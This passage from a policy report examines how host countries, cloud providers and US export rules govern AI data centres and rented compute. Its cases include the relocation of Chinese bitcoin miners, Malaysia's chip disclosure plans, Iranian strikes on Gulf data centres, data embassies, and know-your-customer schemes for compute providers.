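| Share of global hashrate | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | roughly 38% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

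Many machines went abroad, but the table suggests that many others stayed in China. The country's reported hashrate jumped from zero in August to 30.47 exahashes a second in September. The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. They think it more likely that many miners had kept working in secret, hiding their location behind foreign proxy servers until they felt safe enough to use local ones. These miners relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. So even a government with firm control of its grid and police failed to stop mining that made up a fifth of the world's hashrate.

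The six months is also the recovery time for the network as a whole, which includes new machines that manufacturers delivered to other countries. An individual miner whose equipment was in a shipping container earned nothing.

Kazakhstan took in many of the Chinese machines and then ran short of electricity. Its hashrate peaked at 27.31 exahashes a second in October 2021, before repeated power cuts late in the year. In January 2022 the government shut down the internet for about a week during mass protests. The shutdown forced miners to stop, although they were not the target. The grid operator then announced it would cut off miners' electricity for the last week of the month. Yet the Cambridge figure for January is 24.79 exahashes a second, 9% below the peak. A full week offline should lower a monthly average by more than a fifth, so some miners probably had other connections, or capacity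 had grown since October. The government also raised taxes on mining and began closing unregistered sites.

An AI cluster would be harder to move than bitcoin-mining machines. A bitcoin machine works alone and needs only electricity, cooling and a slow internet connection, so its owner can put it on a lorry and plug it in almost anywhere. A training cluster consists of thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data over a fast internal network, often with liquid cooling, and few buildings can house one without months of work. The owner may also need a US licence to ship the chips, and consent from lenders and from customers with long contracts. The cluster would be hard to hide too, because a 100-megawatt site is visible from the air and its electricity use shows up on the grid company's meters.

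However, an AI user can recover faster than the owner of the machines, perhaps within days if it has a checkpoint stored in another country and finds free GPUs. The French provider would probably need more than six months.

### Malaysia's rules, and how little its government can see

Malaysia is the clearest case of a host country regulating the AI chips themselves, which it did under US pressure. In July 2025, it began requiring a permit under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 to export, transit or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin. The rule covers chips that leave the country, so a company that keeps its GPUs in Johor and rents them to a Chinese customer over the network doesn't need this permit.

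Malaysia's next step followed allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would be legally required to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running. Operators will also have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, which makes it more expensive to keep an empty building as cover for chip smuggling.

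The plan has gaps. The duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), and the government doesn't expect to put its data-centre bill before Parliament until 2027. Electricity use is also a poor way to count chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily draws its rated power. Ten megawatts could therefore supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, before counting other equipment. Reliable checks would require inspectors to count the chips on site, and Johari hasn't said whether there will be such inspections.

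For now Malaysia's government knows very little about who uses the data centres on its soil. In late November the ministry had no details of their customers in China. On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the machines, according to the analyst Royce Tan, cited in The Jakarta Post. India would start from a better position because its cybersecurity agency has, since 2022, required data centres and cloud companies to record validated customer names and addresses and keep them for at least five years.

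Malaysia faced this problem with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, which is a tenant that brought its own servers and chips into a data centre there. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate it. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that if such a company buys GPUs for its own use, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Less than two weeks later, Malaysian agencies were checking the company and police were investigating.

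*Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that Johari urged data-centre operators to avoid Megaspeed and its affiliates after Washington blacklisted them. This advice is the closest Malaysia has publicly come to ordering operators to drop a customer. The minister also said the restrictions might be temporary. His general position, as quoted in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, is that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules, which leaves most of the enforcement to the United States.

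### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states have mostly competed to attract data centres, but in 2026 they found that a host also has to protect them. In early March, at the start of the war with Iran, drones "directly struck" two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that came down nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed this, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility.

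The strikes started fires, and the water used to fight them did further damage. The authorities also cut the power. Banking apps and company systems in the region went down, as Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* recounts. More than six months later, over 130 services were still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five at each.

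AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones so that customers can survive the loss of one. The zones lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (WTOP News, 2026). That separation protects against a fire or a local power failure, but a country under drone attack can lose several zones at once. In Bahrain, damage from the Iranian strikes covered more than one zone and effectively took the whole region offline. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said in September it could not restore data held only in one particular zone in the UAE. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

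A host country's own rules can make it harder for customers to keep copies of their data abroad. The UAE generally restricts where domestic companies may keep their data, and it had to let some of them move data abroad while AWS worked on repairs. A customer that obeyed a strict localisation rule and kept no foreign copy could lose all its data in one attack.

The provider's nationality also made the sites a target. The Guards said they struck Amazon in Bahrain because the company supported American military intelligence, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). They later threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia too. A Bahraini bank that rented from Amazon therefore lost its service because of a dispute it had no part in, and the Bahraini government could do little about it.

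Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, for which EnterpriseAM cites a price of $5 million to $20 million, keep out people on the ground but don't stop attacks from the air. Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. The sites that Iran hit were cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be much larger and far more expensive, so they would be easier to hit and cost more to lose. Companies are still building in the Middle East, which has 2.2 gigawatts under construction and about one gigawatt in operation. Amazon and Microsoft both said in August that they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

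### What holds a host back

The economist Raymond Vernon would have expected hosts to use their power more often. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) he described what became known as the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company invests, it can choose among countries, so the host offers low taxes and easy permits. Once the company has invested in something it can't move, such as a mine, the bargaining power passes to the host, which then raises taxes, demands a share of the business or takes it over. Vernon drew mainly on oil and mining, where governments did this in the following years.

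The buildings and power lines of a data centre fit his theory well because they last for decades and can't move, but the chips fit it badly because they lose value quickly. Suppose that a GPU's rental income falls by 30% a year and that it is worthless after five years. A host that seizes it after two years gets 39% of its lifetime income, and after three years only 21%. By comparison, a mine with a 30-year life and steady output still has 93% of its output left after two years. A chip shortage would slow the decline in rents, but even then a host would have only a few years in which seizing the chips pays.

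The host also can't replace the chips without help. A government that nationalises a copper mine can hire engineers and sell the copper to anyone, but one that seizes GPUs will soon need new ones, and the best come from American designers under American export law. The company therefore regains bargaining power with each generation of chips, though much of that power belongs to the chip-supplier state.

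The UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi is a good test because of its size. It is planned to reach five gigawatts, at an estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt including servers, or at least $250 billion in total. Khazna, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador to Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

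Those first 200 megawatts would be worth about $10 billion at the estimated price. If the UAE seized them, it would risk its supply of chips for the other 4.8 gigawatts. AMD and Qualcomm could not replace that supply, since their chips need the same US approvals. Even the finished campus would need new chips. If its chips stayed competitive for four years, it would have to replace 1.25 gigawatts' worth every year. Washington has also set G42's licence-free access to advanced chips to expire on 6 April 2027.

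Part of the money sunk into this campus is the host's, because an Emirati company is putting up the buildings. The main foreign tenant, OpenAI, can still withdraw, since it had not signed a lease as of September 2026, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. With the host invested and the tenant free to leave, the position in Vernon's theory is reversed. This gives the UAE a strong reason to look reliable, and the ambassador has said "We are not hedging."

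The UAE would gain some leverage if American companies came to depend on Gulf capacity. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, told EnterpriseAM that there is already "a genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf. Microsoft, for instance, is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could probably use that leverage to get better terms on chips, taxes or electricity prices, but seizing the data centres would be much less useful to it.

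Hosts without a giant campus face similar pressures on a smaller scale. They lose tax revenue and electricity sales if providers leave, and their own businesses often use the same sites. In his 1 December speech, Malaysia's trade minister reassured operators that they could proceed with their projects. These pressures are weakest in a war or a violent political crisis, such as the one during which Kazakhstan shut down its internet, because a government may then stop caring about next year's investment.

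### Data embassies and investment treaties

Some users want a legal promise that the host country won't interfere, as well as a host with good reasons not to. The strongest form of this promise is the data embassy, a data centre or part of one that a foreign state controls under its own law. Since 2019, Estonia has had one in Luxembourg that holds copies of its core government databases. Luxembourg's officials can't enter it without Estonia's approval.

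Ordinary diplomatic law protects an embassy's premises and archives, but a room of servers without diplomats doesn't clearly qualify. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore signed a separate treaty in 2017. Its preamble calls the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data and information systems.

Immunity of this kind prevents the host's police, courts and bailiffs from searching the protected room, obtaining the data by warrant or seizing the machines. The machines also need electricity and a network connection, which have to be supplied from outside the room. A Luxembourg official told Euronews (2019) that his government "provided data center services along with immunity", and Estonia needs both. A host could respect the immunity in full and still make the machines useless by cutting the power at the street. It would probably be acting in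 bad faith under the treaty, but the guest state would have to complain through diplomatic channels while its servers were down.

Estonia can tolerate this risk because it uses its data embassy in Luxembourg mainly for backup. If the link fails, Estonia still has the original databases at home. A state that trained or ran its AI models in a data embassy would have no original at home to fall back on.

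Saudi Arabia proposed to offer such protection on a much larger scale. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a private hub for its own use, with immunities set by a bilateral agreement. In an extended hub, an approved operator would host data under the foreign state's law, with more limited privileges. In a virtual hub, which would be open to ordinary companies, a Saudi-incorporated provider would store customers' data under the jurisdiction of the customers' home courts, but without diplomatic immunity. The draft has not become law, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

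Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law leaves the host a good deal of control. The Saudi Council of Ministers could terminate any hub to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, adds that the government could enter a hub in an emergency, including a cybersecurity threat. In a virtual hub, it could also act against content it reasonably considered harmful to the kingdom or to another state. These exceptions cover most situations in which a foreign user would need the law's protection. Stephen Beard of the property firm Knight Frank praised the draft in Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?"

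After a termination, the law's protections would continue for at least 120 days so that users could move their data and services, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. This may be the law's most useful clause. 120 days is enough to move even a collection as large as Unit 8200's over a 10-gigabit line, but finding replacement GPUs could well take longer.

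Few states have gone beyond drafts and agreements on data embassies. Bahrain has had a data-embassy law since 2018, and the UAE has signed agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly. Yet EnterpriseAM reported in October 2026 that no Gulf state had its own data embassy abroad, although the strikes had given them a reason to want one. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, told the publication that it is "a big ask" for a country to host sensitive work that it can't see.

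Investment treaties give companies an older form of protection. They typically forbid a host to expropriate a foreign investor without compensation, and many let the investor take the host to international arbitration instead of suing in the host's courts. If Malaysia seized the data centre, the French provider would have a plausible claim under such a treaty. A company that had placed its own GPUs in the building might have one too. A customer that only rents computing time would struggle to show it had made an investment. The Brazilian company would probably have no treaty to rely on in any case, because Brazil has never ratified one that allows investors to sue states.

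Many treaties also make an exception for security. In 2011 the Indian government cancelled a contract to provide satellite capacity to the company Devas Multimedia, citing the armed forces' needs among its reasons. Devas's Mauritian shareholders brought a claim under India's treaty with Mauritius. In 2016 a tribunal decided that the security exception covered the part of the radio spectrum reserved for military use, which it put at no more than 60%, and that India had unlawfully expropriated the rest. It set the compensation only in 2020, at about $111 million plus interest. The award did not give Devas the satellite capacity, and the shareholders had to go to courts in several countries to try to collect the money.

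## What do compute governance proposals ask of cloud providers and host countries?

Proposals for "compute governance", the use of compute to regulate AI, would require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, record how much compute those customers use, and refuse or suspend any who break the rules. Providers would then hold information that a host government may lack. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, could not tell Parliament who was importing AI chips, let alone who was using them. Host countries would have less to do, mainly passing matching laws and exchanging information. The most detailed proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and start from US law because American companies run so much of the world's compute.

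### Why rented compute is easier to control than sold chips

A government that restricts chip sales can decide only once, before a chip leaves the country. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, call chip controls blunt for this reason. The exporting state can't take a chip back or see how the buyer uses it, and a buyer who acquires a few chips at a time can combine them into a large cluster.

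Customers who rent compute get only the hours they pay for. The provider counts those hours for billing and can cap them or end access at any time. If a customer turns out to be a front for an army, the government can have the provider cut it off the next day.

Egan and Heim opposed a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 that would have banned remote use of controlled chips by customers in China and Macau. They expected that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose business and Chinese developers would turn to their own chips or other countries' clouds. They preferred to let most Chinese customers keep renting while providers watched for the few that wanted enough compute to train a leading model.

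Their argument has a limit, because a provider can cut off compute but can't take back a model that a developer has already trained and downloaded. The developer could rent the compute it needs to run the model for many users elsewhere. So the provider has to know who the customer is before the training run ends, and preferably before it starts.

### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and Egan and Heim propose a similar duty for compute providers. Microsoft had already called for one in May 2023. Their version would work in five steps:

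1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total measures how much compute a job used. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the level of models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, and reviewing the threshold regularly.
2. The provider identifies every customer that orders this much compute or gets close to it. It collects proof of incorporation and the names of directors and senior managers. For each beneficial owner (anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it), it also needs a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It checks the answers against government registers, and asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet it.
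3. The provider keeps a running total of each customer's use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the check, the provider ends its access.
4. The provider reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile to the US Commerce Department. Warning signs include owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, heavy data traffic to or from such a country, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
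5. The government decides what happens next. It could order the provider to pause or stop the service. Egan and Heim also want a licence requirement for above-threshold compute for any company on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

The government would have no record of a customer that passes the check and fits no high-risk profile, though the provider would keep its own records. Egan and Heim expect the burden to be small. They think nearly all customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, and that those far above it already negotiate with a sales team that wants to know who will pay.

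Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers then tried to evade the rules by hiding behind shell companies or splitting large transactions into small ones, and compute customers could try both. Providers could compare customer lists to catch a customer that spreads its orders among them, but US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

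### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the identity check part of a wider scheme that gives providers four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects the customer's model and data from theft. It guards the building, keeps the machines' built-in software up to date and separates customers from each other. Heim and colleagues think the usual precautions are enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. They want stricter standards for providers that can host the largest training runs.

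As a record keeper, the provider would store information about its customers and how they use its machines, so that investigators could later trace a harmful model to whoever trained it. It would normally hand over these records only in response to a legal demand or when it suspects a violation, although a government could require automatic reports of very large training runs.

As a verifier, a cloud provider can check customers' claims against its own measurements. For example, a developer might claim to be training several small models, which the law lets it do freely, when it is really training one large model that it should have reported.

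As an enforcer, a cloud provider limits or ends a customer's access. It could refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, or slow a suspicious job while someone investigates. Providers routinely suspend accounts, as the earlier cases show. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

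Providers already do some of this under their own terms of service, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. The proposal would make it a legal duty and involve a regulator. This would probably require new legislation in the United States, because the emergency powers behind existing plans cover only dealings with foreigners.

### What a provider can see without reading the data

Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers can observe on published privacy policies and on conversations with large and small providers.

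| Information | Did providers collect it in 2024? | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, network addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer can have used | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines work together, and roughly on what | To some extent, probably with a loss of speed |
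| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Some did | How much compute the job really used | To some extent, probably with a loss of speed |
| Code, data and settings | No | Which model the customer is training, and on what | Providers normally can't look at these |

A large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside world. A model serving the public sends and receives data over the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

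Software can learn to tell such patterns apart. Classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. This is limited evidence of how well they would work on customers' jobs, because researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and had no reason to hide anything. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that screened 1,000 large jobs would misjudge about 50 of them, which is too many to report to a regulator without further checks. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, then investigating if the measurements don't match.

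Encryption can hide the code, the data and the model even while a chip is working on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer this as "confidential computing" (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). The provider's administrators can't see any of the hidden material, but they can still count the chips and hours used and measure the electricity.

Confidential computing may eventually help the verifier too. The protected part of the chip could issue a signed statement that the customer ran a certain safety test, or did not train on a certain dataset, and reveal nothing else. As of 2024, no one had fully proved this in commercial use.

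### How many chips a large training run needs

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take one chip about 2.9 million days, so a developer would need about 32,500 chips to finish in 90 days.

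The table applies the same arithmetic to smaller runs, assuming 700 watts per chip and a round figure of $2 per chip-hour for rent.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power for the chips alone | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 33 | 23 kilowatts | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 230 kilowatts | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 2.3 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 23 megawatts | $140 million |

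A provider can't overlook a customer that wants 32,500 chips on one fast network for three months, because the provider has to reserve the machines well in advance, plan for the electricity and negotiate a contract worth more than $100 million. An order for 33 chips looks like thousands of others, and the customer may place it on a website with a credit card.

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same run, over 90 days at 34% utilisation. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip, the run would need about 38,000, so they presumably assumed a slower chip. The difference doesn't affect the argument, but newer hardware might. Nvidia's B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as the H100, which reduces the requirement to about 14,000 chips. As chips improve, a run at a fixed FLOP threshold needs fewer of them, so it stands out less each year.

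If the Brazilian company's 4,000 GPUs in Malaysia are H100s, the company would need two years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and would get its 50% warning after one year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold were set at that level, as Egan and Heim first suggested, the company would reach it in about five months.

Chip-hours also overstate the compute used to train the finished model. Developers run experiments and restart training, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer that has used 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with a quarter to half of that. Billing data can rule out that a customer crossed the threshold, but confirming that it did requires closer measurement or information from the customer.

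### The US proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, set out the US government's own KYC scheme in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposed rule dated 29 January 2024. The proposal combined President Biden's order on AI with one that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously.

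Because it originated in cybersecurity, the proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. US providers would have had to verify all their foreign customers, even those renting one small server, and identify the beneficial owners of every account, including American ones. They would also have been responsible for making their foreign resellers do the same, according to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024). A Malaysian company that resells Amazon's capacity would have had to check its customers, but an independent French provider would not have. If the department had reasonable grounds to believe that a foreign person or country was using American IaaS for cyberattacks, it could have restricted or banned their accounts.

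Providers would have had to report any foreign customer's training run that could produce a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

Industry objected. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the proposal's aim but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that flaws would make it ineffective. Providers worried about having to judge what a customer's model could do. Their trade group, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications. That would make compliance much easier, but a customer with something to hide would certify that it had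 nothing to report. The provider's own measurements could at least expose a false statement about the size of a run.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reports on training runs. The customer checks rest on the 2021 order and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in April 2015. Trump extended that emergency again in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). So the proposal seems dormant, but the department could probably revive the customer checks without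 a new presidential order.

Under a separate measure, the November 2026 rule on remote access, foreign data centres are also expected to check who owns their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### Providers and hosts abroad

A know-your-customer (KYC) law that binds only American providers would cover a large share of the world's compute, but the customers it is meant to catch could switch to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to attract data centres with light oversight, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. The United States would then lose business and know less about the customers that worry it most.

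Both papers therefore propose that other countries adopt the same rules. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. Its members write those standards into their own laws, and it publishes a list of countries whose banks warrant extra scrutiny. An equivalent for compute would ask a host country to make all large providers on its territory check their customers, to inspect those providers, and to share what it learns about risky ones.

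Few host countries are close to meeting these proposals. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would cover GPUs but not the customers who use them, and India's record-keeping rule has no compute threshold.

For allies that don't want American companies reporting on their citizens to the US government, Heim and colleagues suggest reporting through the customer's own government. Amazon would report a German company's training run to the German government, which would pass on an agreed part of the information. This avoids some of the legal problems of two earlier data-sharing agreements, which the EU's highest court struck down for failing to protect Europeans' privacy. But a government may be lenient with its own leading AI company, and if the customer is a ministry or an army, the government would receive reports about itself.

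Under what Heim and colleagues call a "club approach", the United States and its partners would sell the most advanced chips only to countries that enforce the common rules. This might persuade countries to join that otherwise wouldn't. Heim and colleagues warn that the approach could damage the American chip industry, and that it works only while the club's chips are clearly the best.

The US government considered bargaining with host governments in this way in early 2026. A draft rule to replace the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have required government-to-government assurances from foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips. For 200,000 or more, the government considered requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.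 A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration.

### Privacy, secrecy and misuse

Lu argues that the US Constitution limits what a monitoring law can require. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and a court may treat a private provider as the government's agent if it searches a customer's files only because the law requires it to. Lu thinks that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy even on someone else's machines. She also argues that a law forcing providers to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment, because courts can treat code as speech and the government may not compel speech.

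These objections are weaker for chip-hours and the length of a run. Providers already record them to bill their customers, and under the "third-party doctrine" information that someone gives to a business generally loses its Fourth Amendment protection. Lu accepts that a law could probably require providers to report such figures. She objects that the 2024 proposal would also have required providers to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and that the draft didn't explain how they could know that without looking inside. Egan and Heim's scheme largely avoids this problem by relying on identity and total compute.

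The constitutional argument offers little protection to customers abroad. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. The Brazilian company would have trouble claiming Fourth Amendment protection for files in Malaysia, even if its provider were American. It would have to rely on the provider's rights, the privacy laws of Brazil and Malaysia, and its own encryption.

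Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, because even measurements that exclude content reveal information. A rival would like to know that a company has just started a run on 30,000 chips, and detailed data about how the chips behave may reveal something about the model's design. Some providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI and so compete with their customers. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep most records themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limits what the government receives but doesn't stop a provider from learning about its competitors. Heim and colleagues also worry that a provider that has invested in a developer may file a false report because both companies would gain from it.

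A state could also misuse the oversight for espionage or political pressure. Heim and colleagues cite China's intelligence law and a 2022 case in which the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to make Microsoft give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They mainly propose confidential computing, which leaves the provider with no readable data to hand over, and reporting through the customer's own government.

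Both remedies protect information but not access to compute. A government that receives a list of the largest foreign customers, with their owners and purposes, could use it to choose whom to hurt by ordering a cut-off. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court show that Washington will use its companies against an institution that many of its allies support. Heim and colleagues want customers that lose access to have a right of appeal. A foreign customer would have more reason to trust the scheme if the law also restricted cut-offs to a short list of violations.

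### Controls on models already in use

The schemes of 2023 and 2024 focus on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this misses a growing part of what AI can do, because developers increasingly improve results during inference, when a finished model answers requests. They let the model reason for longer or try many answers, or they give it tools and memory. In Ansari's illustration, a developer might match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by training one with 10²⁴ FLOP and using more compute on each answer. The smaller run needs about 325 H100s for 90 days, and few providers would scrutinize it.

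The paper rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the inference stage, fifteen of them as "currently deployable". A method gets this rating if at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods, agreed on five, and was more cautious on the other two by one step on a four-step scale.

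Most of the fifteen depend on cooperation from whoever deploys the model. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. A user can also remove an open model's built-in restrictions by retraining it, though controls on the provider's platform may remain in place. Identity checks are harder at this stage than during training, because programs send huge numbers of requests, whereas a training customer signs one large contract.

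## How does the United States restrict remote use of its chips in other countries?

Since 19 November 2026, a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited how much computing power data centres abroad may rent to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires customer checks much like those Egan and Heim proposed. It works through export law, so it binds the French provider in Malaysia as well as Amazon.

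### How companies that couldn't buy chips came to rent them

US export rules cover goods, software and technology. They require a licence for some exports from the United States, some re-exports from one foreign country to another, and some "in-country transfers" (changes of user or use within a foreign country). In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion that these rules don't apply to renting out computing capacity. It took the same view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

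This mattered much more after October 2022, when BIS began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company that could no longer buy the chips could rent them in Singapore or Malaysia, and its provider needed no licence to serve it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of these chips. Some of the imported chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese companies could also rent them abroad, which seemed lawful.

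In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to chips shipped to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without a licence. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), did not expressly mention renting chips. In the same document, BIS asked for public comments on how to deal with access through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which suggests that it considered the problem unsolved.

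The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. Companies in 18 allied countries could have received unlimited chips, while arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Every other country would have had a default allocation. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives this allocation in BIS's units, which convert to about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS later clarified, presumably in its guidance of 31 May 2026, that certain older chip controls still applied, but the status of rented compute remained unsettled.

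BIS restricted remote access in January 2026, but only as a condition for selling chips to China. Under that month's rule, it considers licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026), and the exporter must list the intended remote users. The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and requires an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it leaves. These terms apply to companies that want a licence, so they did not affect a data centre in Malaysia that already had its chips.

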